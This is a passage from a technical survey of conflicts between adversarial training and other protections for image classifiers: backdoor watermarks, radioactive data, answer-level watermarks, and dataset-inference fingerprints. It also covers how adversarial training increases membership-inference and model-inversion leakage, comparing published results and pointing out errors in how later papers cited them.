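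ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + m) ≤ [ the maximum of ℓ(x + m + r) over ‖r‖ ≤ γ ] − ℓ(x + m)

The right-hand side is how much an attacker can raise the loss on the marked image. Adversarial training is meant to keep this small, so it teaches the model to ignore the kind of tiny change that the owner needs it to react to. Training on the marked images separately doesn't help, because the model still learns from all the other images to ignore changes of that size.

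The inequality doesn't predict scores as low as 0.000, because these models still make many mistakes under attack and the right-hand side is therefore well above zero. But a radioactive mark is not the worst change an attacker could make to an adversarially trained model, so its effect should be far below the maximum.

Marking more of the data did not help either. Szyller and Asokan raised the marked share from 10% to 20% and 35%. Without adversarial training, this raised the scores but reduced accuracy somewhat. With adversarial training, the scores stayed near zero and accuracy still fell, so the combination got worse.

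This is a problem for data vendors, because someone who has taken a marked dataset can remove the evidence with adversarial training, a standard method that also makes the model harder to fool. On CIFAR-10, this reduced accuracy by about 4 points, from 85% to 81%. A buyer who used adversarial training with no intention of hiding anything would remove the mark just as thoroughly.

### Signs of a weak attack

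There are reasons besides the high 82% on CIFAR-10 to suspect that Szyller and Asokan's attack was weak. They don't report how many steps their projected gradient descent took or how often it restarted. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so an effective attack should never produce a robust accuracy above ordinary accuracy. In the MNIST runs with radioactive data, robust accuracy averaged 95% and ordinary accuracy 94%. On CIFAR-10 both were 81%. Rounding could explain the one-point excess on MNIST, but an attack that can change every pixel by up to 10/255 should lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 by much more than a rounding error.

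The baseline is also uncertain. One table gives the ordinary accuracy of adversarial training alone on CIFAR-10 as 88%, but two others give 82%. If 82% were right, it would equal the robust accuracy, which would mean the attack did not lower that model's accuracy either. The lower figure may be a copying error.

By comparison, Duddu and colleagues tuned their attacks individually and found that robust accuracy was 10 points lower than ordinary accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and 36 points lower on UTKFace. Their datasets and training method differ, so these figures are only a rough guide to the gap a stronger attack would produce.

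Even with a weak attack, the comparison shows that mistakes were at least easier to find in watermarked models, since the same attack succeeded more often against them. A strong attack would find more mistakes in both kinds of model, and the gap could grow or shrink. If it reduced the accuracy of both CIFAR-10 models to about 45%, the conflict would disappear. The finding that radioactive data leaves robustness intact is also uncertain because the attack was weak, but the loss of the radioactive mark doesn't depend on the attack.

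Rerunning the backdoor experiment with a stronger attack would settle much of this. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library for testing how defences affect unrelated risks. The library includes both adversarial training and backdoor watermarks, but its built-in evasion attack is also projected gradient descent, so a convincing rerun would need to add a stronger attack such as AutoAttack.

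### How later papers reversed the finding

In this experiment, watermark accuracy did not fall on any of the three datasets, but robust accuracy fell on all of them. Two later papers reverse this result, citing the experiment as evidence that adversarial training damages the backdoor watermark. Duddu and colleagues cite Szyller and Asokan for the claim that adversarial training "suppresses the influence of backdoors" used for watermarking. Sharma and colleagues credit Szyller and Asokan with confirming a conflict because adversarial training "suppresses introduced watermarks in most cases". *Elevating Defenses* (2023), a paper by Thakkar and colleagues on combining the two protections, reports the direction of the effect correctly.

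The claim does hold for radioactive data, and the later papers may have conflated the two results. Szyller and Asokan could have added to the confusion by writing in one caption that radioactive data fails because robust accuracy drops almost to zero. Their figures show that it was the mark's score that dropped.

An engineer misled by this error will expect the watermark to fail, check watermark accuracy, find it at 97% or more, and conclude that the combination works. That check would not show that the model has become easier to fool. The error also affects how Duddu and colleagues judge their rule for predicting conflicts. They count this pair as a correct prediction, but that prediction depends on the assumption that adversarial training disables the backdoor.

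Duddu and colleagues accepted the earlier verdict and did not retest the pair. Sharma and colleagues retested it on CIFAR-10 with the same type of network but a different watermark, a 5×5 patch on a tenth of the training images. They used TRADES, a version of adversarial training that penalises the model when its prediction for an altered image differs from its prediction for the original. They report a conflict but don't say which metric fell. By their definition, a drop of more than 2% in ordinary accuracy would count as a conflict, and adversarial training often causes that by itself.

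Adversarial training may well have weakened their watermark. Szyller and Asokan's result, which concerns 100 unrelated pictures with random labels, may not carry over to a patch shared by thousands of images. Showing that adversarial training suppresses patch watermarks would require publishing the watermark accuracy with and without adversarial training.

### Repairs that failed

Szyller and Asokan first tried weaker adversarial training. On Fashion-MNIST, cutting the perturbation budget from 0.25 to 0.1 (where 1 is the full range of pixel brightness) ended the conflict. But they also measured robust accuracy at the smaller budget, which is an easier test, and the model has no meaningful protection against larger perturbations. On CIFAR-10, a lower budget did not end the conflict.

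When the trigger set was cut from 100 images to 25, MNIST clearly showed no conflict, but both other datasets still did. An owner can still prove ownership with 25 triggers, but reducing the set worsens the conflict with private training.

Training the trigger set separately had worked well with DP-SGD, so Szyller and Asokan tried it here, using adversarial training on the main dataset and ordinary training on the triggers. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 65% to 69%, still 13 points below the level without a watermark, while watermark accuracy fell from 97% to 90%. On Fashion-MNIST robust accuracy stayed at 51%. But the results became more consistent, with the standard deviation falling from 11 points to 5 on Fashion-MNIST and from 9 to 1 on MNIST.

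It makes sense that separate training worked with DP-SGD but not with adversarial training. It helps a model learn the triggers, which was difficult under DP-SGD. Under adversarial training, the model had already learned the triggers, and their presence caused the harm. The small gain on CIFAR-10 fits the idea that adversarial training had been widening the region of wrong answers around each trigger.

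These failures don't prove that robustness and watermarks are incompatible. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, study the trade-off mathematically. They prove that every learning task has at least one of the following:

- a watermark
- an adversarial defence
- a transferable attack, meaning an efficient algorithm whose queries look like ordinary data and yet fool every efficient defender

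The theorem guarantees at least one of the three but doesn't rule out having two. Głuch and colleagues also show that an adversarial defence against all attackers exists for any task of bounded VC dimension. (The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of examples that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way.) For a subclass of these tasks, watermarks that are secure against fast attackers also exist, so both protections are possible in principle. The theorem doesn't show how to combine them in a particular image classifier.

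### Watermarks made from larger changes

*Elevating Defenses* keeps the watermark in the training data but uses adversarial examples as the trigger images instead of traffic signs. These examples resemble the images that adversarial training already produces. The approach builds on a scheme by Le Merrer and colleagues, in which the owner trains the model to classify certain adversarial examples correctly. Other models tend to misclassify these examples, so correct answers suggest that a model is a copy.

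Adversarial training undermines that inference. Namba and Sakuma objected in 2019 that the scheme could flag independently trained models as copies. Adversarial training teaches a model to classify adversarial examples correctly, so a competitor's model trained this way on independent data would also get many of the scheme's examples right.

As Duddu and colleagues summarise it, the proposed solution is for the owner to build the watermark with a larger perturbation than the budget, γ, used in adversarial training. An innocent model trained to resist changes up to γ should still fail on larger ones, while the owner's model has learned those images. The larger perturbation would also avoid the problem with radioactive data, whose marks are small enough for adversarial training to cancel.

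However, the owner knows only the budget used for their own model. A competitor may have trained with a larger budget, and then the watermark examples would fall within the range that the competitor's model resists. Before accusing anyone, the owner would need to know how often independent models trained with various budgets pass the test. Larger changes are also easier to see, so a thief who watches incoming queries is more likely to spot the test and refuse to answer.

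### Watermarks added to the answers

The other option leaves training alone. In DAWN, a scheme that Duddu and colleagues tested, the owner's service deliberately gives wrong answers to a small fraction of queries, 0.2% in their experiments. Anyone who trains a copy on the service's answers also trains it on the wrong ones. The owner can then use those queries as a trigger set and check whether the copy gives the same wrong answers. The owner's model never learns a false label, so its robustness should not change. Customers would see robust accuracy fall by at most 0.2 percentage points, because the service falsifies only 0.2% of its answers.

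The results fit this expectation. With adversarial training and DAWN together, the copied model for Fashion-MNIST reproduced 100% of the planted answers, and the owner's model had a robust accuracy of 80.4%. On UTKFace, the figures were 81% and 42.0%. These robustness figures are more trustworthy than Szyller and Asokan's because they come from tests with stronger attacks.

Both are higher than with adversarial training alone, which gave 76.6% and 37.4%. DAWN doesn't change the model, so it can't have caused the improvement, and differences between experiments are a more likely cause. Duddu and colleagues also tried adding only an explanation tool, which shows how much each part of an input influenced the answer and also leaves the model unchanged. Robust accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was 79.0% with the tool and 79.4% with both the tool and DAWN. Gaps of two to four points between their experiments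 therefore mean little, even though the reported standard deviations on Fashion-MNIST are below one point.

The ownership evidence is weaker on UTKFace. Judging by the published percentages, the copy appears to have learned from answers to the 10,667 test images. In that case only 21 answers were false, and the average copy reproduced 17 of them. The task has two classes, so random guessing would match at least 17 about once in 280 attempts. An accurate model that was not copied should match fewer than random guessing would, because the planted answers are wrong. Models without the watermark matched only 13% of them. A thief who makes more queries would collect more false answers and leave stronger evidence.

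DAWN gives honest customers a deliberately wrong answer about once in 500 queries. That may be acceptable for sorting photographs of clothes but hardly for reading medical scans.

An answer-level watermark also protects only against thieves who train a copy of the model on its answers. The mark exists only in those answers, so a thief who copies the model's file gets a model without the mark. The watermark would therefore not help the training service in the opening example, whose customers hold the file and can switch off the false answers.

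## Fingerprints that leave the model unchanged

A fingerprint uses a model's existing behaviour as evidence of ownership, since a thief who copies the model's file also copies its behaviour. Fingerprints should avoid the conflicts that affect backdoor watermarks because they have no trigger set. DP-SGD prevents a model from learning a trigger set, and a trigger set makes an adversarially trained model easier to fool. Fingerprints also need no retraining, so an owner can use one for a model already in service.

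Fingerprinting can't change a model's accuracy, robust accuracy or ε, because the owner only sends queries to the finished model. But another defence can still weaken the fingerprint. Dataset inference relies on a model behaving differently on its training records than on unseen ones. DP-SGD limits that difference, and adversarial training moves the decision boundary from which the test measures distances.

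### How dataset inference works

*Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) introduced a test based on how far records lie from a model's decision boundary. The test takes ten random walks from each record to the boundary with each of three kinds of noise, which gives 30 distances per record. A small two-layer network, the distinguisher, is trained on these distances to give low scores to the owner's training records and high scores to public records that the owner's model has never seen. A t-test then checks whether, on a suspect model, the public records score higher on average than the owner's records by more than chance would explain.

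The method's strength comes from pooling many records. Maini and colleagues analysed a simple linear classifier with 50,000 training records and 900 features of pure noise. Guessing whether a single record was in the training data is barely better than chance, but a test that averages over the whole training set almost never fails. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, ten records were enough to identify most stolen models. The p-value was about 10⁻²⁷ for a copy the thief had fine-tuned and 10⁻⁴ for one trained only on labels from the owner's model.

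### Opposite findings about the same test

Szyller and Asokan combined dataset inference with DP-SGD at ε = 3 and, separately, with adversarial training. The p-value stayed below 10⁻³⁰ for both combinations on all three datasets, so they found no conflict.

Sharma and colleagues report a conflict for both pairs. They also used CIFAR-10 and the same type of network, with 100 records for the fingerprint and a cut-off of 0.01. They suggest that the results for adversarial training may differ because they used TRADES, while Szyller and Asokan used projected gradient descent. They object that Szyller and Asokan published no robust accuracy for this pair, but this matters little because the fingerprint's queries can't affect robust accuracy.

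For private training, they point to the two groups' different privacy metrics, but these can't explain the conflict because a fingerprint can't change either one. The privacy settings make the result more puzzling, since a fingerprint that survives at ε = 3 should be easier to detect in the models of Sharma and colleagues, who trained with the much weaker guarantee of ε = 50.

They don't say which metric fell or by how much, but it was probably the fingerprint's own score. DP-SGD also lowers ordinary accuracy, which could count as a conflict under their rules. But if that were the cause, they should also have flagged DP-SGD combined with an explanation tool that, like the fingerprint, leaves the model unchanged, and they found no conflict there. Their threshold for a conflict is low, so the weakened fingerprint might still be strong evidence of theft.

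Another of their results suggests that some of the differences they report are noise. When they added dataset inference to a stack of five other defences, robust accuracy improved by more than 5%. Dataset inference only queries the finished model, which can't change its accuracy, so the improvement must come from retraining or from the measurement. Szyller and Asokan's finding is better documented, with ten runs per pair and published p-values, but its scope is narrower than it seems.

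### When the thief uses adversarial training

Szyller and Asokan returned to dataset inference in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (Szyller, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which considers a thief who steals the owner's training data and uses adversarial training to avoid detection. The p-value rose to 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and 0.43 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, so the test would not have detected the theft. Adversarial training also lowered the accuracy of the thief's model from 92% to 86% on CIFAR-10 and from 73% to 60% on CIFAR-100.

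Both experiments used the same attack and perturbation budget on CIFAR-10, but the earlier one found a p-value below 10⁻³⁰. The most likely reason for the reversal is that in the later experiment, the distinguisher was trained on the owner's ordinary model and then applied to an adversarially trained one. In the earlier experiment, the owner used adversarial training, so the distinguisher was presumably trained on and applied to models of the same kind.

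If so, adversarial training changes the pattern of distances without removing the difference between training and unseen records. An owner might then catch this thief by training a second distinguisher on an adversarially trained model. Szyller and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, varying the maximum length of the random walks from 25 to 200 steps, but it didn't help.

A company that wants both defences faces the opposite mismatch. Its own model is adversarially trained, but a thief who copies the model through its answers may well use ordinary training. The distinguisher would then be applied to a less robust model than the one it was trained on. Szyller and Asokan's p-values appear to describe only the protected models, so they don't show whether the company could recognise such a copy.

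Another study that Sharma and colleagues cite in support of their finding concerns a different kind of fingerprint. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum, in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (2019), search for adversarial examples that fool the owner's model and its copies but not independent models. Adversarial training from scratch was the most effective way to remove this fingerprint, which is unsurprising because it trains a model to resist the kind of input that the fingerprint consists of. According to Duddu and colleagues, the fingerprint fails whether the owner or the thief uses adversarial training. This failure is weak evidence about dataset inference, which doesn't depend on fooling the model with chosen inputs.

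Sharma and colleagues also found a robustness defence that did not conflict with dataset inference. It does not change training, but passes each input through an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its input and can filter out small alterations. Neither the robustness score nor the fingerprint score changed when the two were combined. This fits the idea that the conflict comes from moving the decision boundary during training.

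### Accusing an innocent model

The most serious weakness of dataset inference is that it can flag an innocent party's model as stolen, even when no other defence is used. In an appendix, Szyller and Asokan split CIFAR-10's training images at random into two halves. The owner trained a model on one half, and an innocent party trained a model on the other. The test gave a p-value of 10⁻²³ for the owner's model and 10⁻¹² for the innocent party's.

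Szyller and colleagues repeated the experiment five times. The table compares their averages with the results Maini and colleagues published for stolen models. All figures are for CIFAR-10 with ten of the owner's records. A larger difference in score means stronger evidence of theft.

| Suspect model | Stolen? | Difference in score | p-value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the owner's data with another network design | yes | 1.40 | 10⁻¹⁰ | Maini and colleagues |
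| Trained on separate data from the same collection | no | 1.14 | 10⁻⁸ | Szyller and colleagues |
| Trained on labels from the owner's model | yes | 1.01 | 10⁻⁴ | Maini and colleagues |
| Trained on the owner's data with adversarial training | yes | 0.12 | 0.15 | Szyller and colleagues |
| Trained on the public comparison records | no | −0.29 | 0.46 | Szyller and colleagues |

The two studies used owners' models trained on different amounts of data, so small differences between rows mean little. But the evidence against the innocent model in the second row was stronger than the evidence against the real copy in the third, so no cut-off would flag the copy without also flagging the innocent model. Testing more records made the problem worse, because the innocent model's p-value kept falling.

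On CIFAR-100, the innocent model's p-value averaged about 0.01, so it would be accused under Duddu and colleagues' cut-off of 0.05 but not under Szyller and Asokan's cut-off of 0.001.

The original tests missed this problem because their innocent model was a poor control. It had been trained on the public records that the test uses for comparison, as in the last row of the table. Training moves the boundary away from those records, so the comparison favours the model. A real competitor would probably have trained on neither set.

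Szyller and colleagues support their experiment with two proofs, neither of which fully explains it. The first concerns the linear classifier. If the owner tests k records, the training set has m records and D features are pure noise, the probability of accusing an innocent model is

1 − Φ(√(kD) / (2√(2m)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With D = 10 and m = 50,000, this is about 49% for ten records and still 31% for 10,000. But the formula assumes that the owner sets the cut-off halfway between the score differences expected for innocent and stolen models. Dataset inference demands a small p-value instead, so in this setting it would usually return an inconclusive result.

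The other proof shows that, with probability at least one half, two neural networks of the same design trained on separate data from the same distribution place records at similar average distances from the boundary. The test may therefore be unable to tell the networks apart, but the theorem is equally consistent with the test clearing both.

The innocent model treated the owner's images differently from the public ones, although it had trained on neither. This may be because CIFAR-10's official training and test images differ slightly, or because the experiment processed them differently. The two halves of the training set may also contain some nearly identical pictures. Szyller and colleagues tried a larger distinguisher and one trained on more varied data, but the p-values for the innocent model were still 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻¹¹.

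A better comparison set might help more. Before training, an owner could shuffle the data and set some records aside, without using or publishing them. If a model was trained on neither group, its results on the two should then differ only by chance. This method can't support a claim about a model whose owner has already trained on all the available data.

### What a low p-value shows about private models

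False accusations also cast doubt on the finding that dataset inference survives DP-SGD. If the test gives an innocent model a p-value of 10⁻¹², it could also give a low p-value to a private model that has kept almost nothing about its training records. With 10,000 records in each group, a gap of only a sixth of a standard deviation is enough to produce a p-value below 10⁻³⁰.

A real fingerprint in a private model is possible in theory. Maini and colleagues predicted that useful levels of privacy would not stop dataset inference, because it pools weak evidence from many records. At ε = 3, ignoring δ, each tested record can strengthen the evidence by a factor of at most about 20. A valid test could therefore reach a p-value of 10⁻³⁰ with 24 records if the model leaked as much as the guarantee allows, but models trained with DP-SGD usually leak much less.

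The missing control is a DP-SGD model trained on the innocent party's half of the data. If that model's p-value were also tiny, the result for the owner's private model would not show whether the fingerprint had survived.

### Using the test as proof

Two parties could innocently end up with similar data. They may buy synthetic records from a vendor that generates a separate set for each client from the same source, or they may collect data independently while working on the same narrow problem. Szyller and Asokan therefore warn against dataset inference wherever an owner can't guarantee that the training data is unique.

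Research on membership inference offers a way to check how often such a test makes false accusations. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) argues that false positives are far more harmful than missed detections, and evaluates attacks by how well they work at low false-positive rates. Its attack trains up to 256 "shadow models", with each record included in the training data of exactly half of them, to show how models behave with and without that record.

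Szyller and colleagues suggest using shadow models to make dataset inference more reliable. An owner could train many innocent models and count how many the test wrongly flags. This would be expensive and would support much weaker claims than the published p-values do. Even if the test flagged none of 256 innocent models, the true rate of false accusations could still be about 1%. The owner would also need data like that of the accused company, which may be hard to get.

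The problem was still open in 2025. In his slides *Meta concerns in MLSecPriv May2025* (2025), N. Asokan, a co-author of both studies, listed dataset inference as prone to false positives and false negatives under certain conditions.

Dataset inference can also expose private training data, a risk that the conflict test doesn't measure. To check a suspect model through its public interface, the owner must send it real training records, at roughly 300 queries per record. If those records describe patients, each one tested gives the suspected thief a patient's data, even if DP-SGD had kept the model from revealing it. Szyller and colleagues point to oblivious inference, a cryptographic method that lets a model answer a query without its operator seeing the input, but the suspect would have to install the software for it.

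## How adversarial training increases leakage of training data

Adversarial training widens the difference between a model's behaviour on training images and on unseen ones. Membership inference detects this difference, so adversarial training can expose training records even if the owner never sends them to anyone. Dataset inference, by contrast, exposes records only when the owner sends them to a suspect.

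### Why training images stand out in a robust model

Adversarial training teaches a model to give the same answer for every image within the budget γ of a training image, but much of this stability doesn't carry over to unseen images. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model withstood an attack on 96% of its training images but only 47% of test images. Someone who wants to know whether a photograph was in the training set can therefore try to turn it into an adversarial example, and guess "yes" if the attempt fails. This test would not work on an ordinary model, because the attack fooled the ordinary CIFAR-10 model on every training and test image.

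The robust model also had a wider gap between training and test accuracy on unaltered images. Both models classified nearly all their training images correctly, but test accuracy was 87% for the robust model and 95% for the ordinary one.

Each training image also has more influence on a robust model, probably because the model has to fit a whole region around the image. Song and colleagues removed ten CIFAR-10 images at a time, one per class, retrained the model and measured how much its confidence on those images changed. Across the 60 images they tested, confidence changed more for the robust model than for the standard one.

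### Membership advantage

To measure the leak, Song and colleagues give the attacker a record that is equally likely to come from the training set or from unseen data. If the attacker guesses its origin correctly with probability A, then

membership advantage = 2 × (A − 0.5)

Random guessing gives an advantage of 0 and perfect guessing gives 1, or 100%. Suppose an attacker tests 500 training images and 500 unseen ones, and flags an image as a training image whenever the model's confidence is above 0.9. If 400 training images and 250 unseen ones exceed 0.9, the attacker correctly classifies those 400 training images and the other 250 unseen ones, or 650 of the 1,000 images. A is then 0.65 and the advantage is 30%. The advantage also equals the share of training images flagged (80%) minus the share of unseen images flagged (50%).

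By that subtraction, trying to fool the robust CIFAR-10 model gives an advantage of 96% − 47% = 49%. The best threshold attack that Song and colleagues ran on it reached 51%. On Fashion-MNIST, both methods give 29%. A developer can therefore get a rough first estimate of the leak by measuring robust accuracy on both the training set and the test set. This estimate can be too low, as on a set of face photographs where it is 21% but the best attack reached 38%.

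### The 2019 experiments

Song and colleagues used CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and Yale Face, which contains photographs of 38 people under different lighting and provided 1,900 training images. They tested three empirical defences, which train on adversarial examples found by an attack: standard adversarial training with projected gradient descent, a distributional version that replaces the fixed limit on how much an image can be changed with a penalty on the size of the change, and TRADES.

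They also tested three certified defences. These calculate an upper limit on the loss that any change within the budget could cause, and train the model to lower that limit. If the model's answer is still correct in this calculated worst case, no attack within the budget can change it.

The simplest attack flagged an image as training data when the model's confidence in the correct label was above a threshold. A second attack applied the threshold to the model's confidence on an adversarial version of the image, and a third, for certified models, to the lowest confidence the calculation allowed. Song and colleagues chose the thresholds that worked best on the data, so their figures are for a well-tuned attacker. The table gives the advantage of the best attack on each model.

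| Training method | Yale Face | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12% | 14% | 15% |
| Standard adversarial training | 38% | 29% | 51% |
| Distributional version | 28% | 19% | 34% |
| TRADES | 31% | 18% | 34% |
| Certified, duality | 29% | 1% | not tested |
| Certified, abstract interpretation | 34% | 2% | not tested |
| Certified, interval bounds | 52% | 5% | not tested |

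The leak is not limited to images. On a set of smartphone motion readings, adversarial training raised the advantage from 11% to 20%.

Some of the increase depends on the attacker's access. Making adversarial examples by projected gradient descent requires the model's gradients, which an attacker who can only send queries would have to estimate. An attack that used only the model's confidence on unaltered images still had an advantage of 50% against standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but only 17% on Fashion-MNIST, barely above the 14% for an ordinary model. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact perturbation budget used in training. On Yale Face models trained with a budget of 8/255, attacks with 9/255 or 10/255 worked best.

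Leakage also varies widely between classes, which averages obscure. In a stronger version of the attack, Song and colleagues made nine adversarial examples from each CIFAR-10 image, one aimed at each wrong label, and trained a small network to predict membership from the model's outputs. The network was correct for 69% of car images and 91% of cat images, giving advantages of 38% and 81%.

Weaker adversarial training leaked less. On CIFAR-10, the advantage was 33% with a perturbation budget of 2/255, 45% with 4/255 and 51% with 8/255. Training on adversarial versions of only half the images, and leaving the rest unaltered, cut the advantage from 51% to 34% and lowered robust accuracy by only 3 points. This looks like a good trade-off, although robustness was measured against only one kind of attack.

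### Certified training leaks when the model fits its data

Song and colleagues conclude that all six defences make membership inference easier. Their results support this for Yale Face but not for Fashion-MNIST, where all three certified models leaked less than the ordinary model. The survey *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) still describes this leakage as a general trade-off between robustness and privacy, including for certified defences.

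Song and colleagues attribute the exception to the certified models fitting Fashion-MNIST poorly. These models were 75% to 90% accurate on training images, compared with at least 98% for the empirical defences. Certified training has to allow for a calculated worst case that is more severe than any real attack, and the networks were too small to do this for 60,000 images.

One test trained models on only 10,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. With so little data, even an ordinary model gave attackers an advantage of 43%. Certified training raised this to 57% at a perturbation budget of 0.75/255. At 1.5/255, the model no longer fitted all its training images, and the advantage fell to 45%. Certified training therefore offers no privacy protection of its own, and low leakage may only mean that the model has learned its training images less well.

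### Stronger attacks at low false-positive rates

Membership advantage averages over all guesses, so it can hide serious leaks. An attack that flags 5 of 500 training images and no unseen ones has an advantage of only 1%, even though every image it flags was in the training set. Later work therefore fixes a low false-positive rate, often 0.1%, and counts how many training records the attack finds.

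LiRA, the shadow-model attack from *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, fits one bell curve to the confidence of the models trained with a record and another to the confidence of those trained without it, then computes

Λ = (probability of the target model's confidence under the "with" curve) / (probability under the "without" curve)

A large Λ suggests that the record was in the training set. An unusual photograph may get low confidence even from a model that trained on it, so a strict confidence threshold misses it. LiRA can still identify it as a training record if models trained without it give it even lower confidence.

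*On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) compared a loss threshold with LiRA on ordinary CIFAR-100 models. The loss threshold, which is equivalent to the simplest attack of Song and colleagues, correctly identified whether a record was in the training data 75% of the time. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, however, LiRA found 26% of the training records, while the loss threshold found only 0.14%, little better than flagging records at random.

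Li and colleagues ran LiRA against models adversarially trained with a perturbation budget of 8/255. For each training method, they trained 128 models, each on a random half of 60,000 images. Two of the methods included adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which alters the model's weights as well as the images during training to increase the loss. This makes it harder for the model to fit the training set exactly. The gap in the table is accuracy on training images minus accuracy on unseen ones.

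| Training method | CIFAR-10 gap | CIFAR-10 records found | CIFAR-100 gap | CIFAR-100 records found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7 points | 8% | 30 points | 34% |
| Adversarial training with AWP | 11 points | 11% | 31 points | 40% |
| TRADES with AWP | 11 points | 12% | 45 points | 58% |
| TRADES | 16 points | 18% | 49 points | 60% |
| Standard adversarial training | 17 points | 24% | 48 points | 69% |

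The 2019 finding also holds for a much stronger attack. Standard adversarial training nearly tripled the share of training records the attack identified on CIFAR-10 and doubled it on CIFAR-100. The practical effect depends on what share of the attacker's candidate records were in the training set. If one in 100 was, then at the CIFAR-10 rates, about 71% of the attacker's claims that a record was in the training set would be correct for the model with standard adversarial training, compared with 45% for the ordinary model.

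### Does the leak remain when overfitting is controlled?

AWP removed most of the increase in the share of records LiRA found. On CIFAR-10, that share was 10.6% with AWP (with a standard deviation of 3.5 points across models) and 8.2% with ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, a difference of about 6 points remained. AWP reduced average leakage less. The accuracy figures Li and colleagues report imply a membership advantage on CIFAR-10 of 27% for ordinary training, 58% for standard adversarial training and 44% with AWP. AWP therefore seems to have protected the most exposed records best.

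Overfitting looks like the main reason these robust models leak more, and *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning* (2024) gives the same explanation. Among the five methods in the table, those with a wider accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 leaked more records, and the pattern nearly holds on CIFAR-100. Li and colleagues argue that overfitting explains less of the leak than earlier work suggested, because they found only a weak correlation between the accuracy gap and LiRA's success (0.22 on CIFAR-10). But they calculated that correlation across methods of data augmentation, such as blending or recolouring images.

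The Fashion-MNIST models in the 2019 experiments are further evidence that robustness itself need not cause the leakage. Standard adversarial training gave a robust accuracy of 68% and a membership advantage of 29%. Song and colleagues added a penalty that pushes the model to process clean and adversarial images similarly. Robust accuracy rose to 79%, while the advantage fell to 3%, well below the ordinary model's 14%. The model trained with interval bounds had an advantage of only 5%, and its answers were provably stable and correct on 74% of test images, so it was more robust than the model given standard adversarial training, however strong the attack.

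This protection lowered accuracy to 86% to 87% for these two models, compared with 92% for the ordinary one. The low leakage figures also come from threshold attacks, and LiRA might reveal more leakage. On Yale Face, the advantage with the same penalty was still 26%, more than twice the ordinary model's.

Reducing a model's confidence in all its answers is a less convincing fix. Song and colleagues did this with temperature scaling, which divides the model's internal scores by a number T before converting them to confidences, and their attacks became less accurate. But an attacker who sees all the confidences and knows T can take logarithms and multiply by T to recover the original scores up to a constant. That is enough to restore the original confidences, so temperature scaling does not protect the training data from this attacker.

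Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, shows mathematically that adversarial training can also reduce the leak. In the example he analyses, every feature averages μ in one class and −μ in the other, with standard deviation σ, and a linear classifier learns from n examples. Hayes measures the leak by the difference in average loss between unseen and training examples. Dividing his formula for adversarial training by the one for ordinary training gives

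robust leak / ordinary leak = exp(−n(γ² + 2γμ) / 2σ²) + exp(−n(γ² − 2γμ) / 2σ²) − 1

With μ = σ = 1 and ten examples, a budget of 0.5 makes the leak about 40 times as large, although both leaks are small. A budget of 2 makes it practically zero, but a change that large can turn a typical example of one class into a typical example of the other, so no classifier could resist it. For any budget below 2μ, the second exponential grows with n, and with enough data the robust model leaks more.

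Hayes's experiments follow the same pattern. Robust CIFAR-10 models trained on 200 to 500 images leaked less than ordinary ones, but few developers would use so little data. With more data, both kinds of model leaked less, and leakage fell faster in the ordinary models. Extra training data should therefore reduce a robust model's leakage, but may not reduce it to the level of an ordinary model's.

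Early stopping may also reduce leakage. Rice, Wong and Kolter found in 2020 that it limits overfitting in robust models, as Hayes notes. Li and colleagues trained every model for the full 100 passes through the data, so their figures for standard adversarial training probably overstate the leakage from a model whose developer stopped earlier. Running LiRA on robust models at several stopping points would measure the difference.

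The ordinary models in these comparisons are not a very demanding baseline either. Li and colleagues' ordinary models classified 100% of their training images correctly, so they were overfitted too. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that standard measures against overfitting, or starting from a pretrained model, make LiRA much less successful without lowering accuracy. Waheed and colleagues found that a well-trained model for CelebA, a large set of celebrity photographs, was not susceptible to LiRA, and deliberately overfitted another model to test their AMULET library's version of the attack. They did not run the attack on adversarially trained models. A robust model that leaks no more than an overfitted ordinary model could still leak much more than a carefully trained ordinary model.

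*DeMem* (2024) proposes a training method that directly addresses the memorisation of individual records. It reports that the method improves privacy and preserves robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for both standard adversarial training and TRADES. Private adversarial training is another possible remedy.

### Reconstructing images and inferring attributes

Unlike membership inference, which needs a candidate record to test, model inversion tries to reconstruct what the training images looked like, for instance by searching for a face that the model confidently recognises as a particular person. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, adapted these attacks to each model and recovered training faces at 1.16 to 6.59 times the rates measured in standard tests. The rates rose for undefended models, adversarially trained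 models and models with privacy defences. With the adapted attacks, the models that better resisted adversarial examples also leaked more through reconstruction.

Reconstruction of training data may be harder to prevent than membership leakage, because overfitting is probably not the only cause. Searching for an input that an ordinary model classifies with confidence often produces a meaningless pattern. A robust model is less sensitive to such patterns, so the search is more likely to end at a realistic face. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) likewise attributes resistance to inversion to features that are not adversarially robust. Smith and colleagues leave open whether a practical defence can reduce reconstruction without lowering robustness.

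Adversarial training has no clear effect on attribute inference, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to guess a hidden trait such as race or sex. On census records, Waheed and colleagues found that the attack's accuracy rose by only about 2 percentage points for either trait. On face photographs, accuracy for race rose from 67% to 72% at one limit on perturbation size but only to 68% at a larger limit, with standard errors of 3 to 6 points.

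### Copying a robust model by querying it

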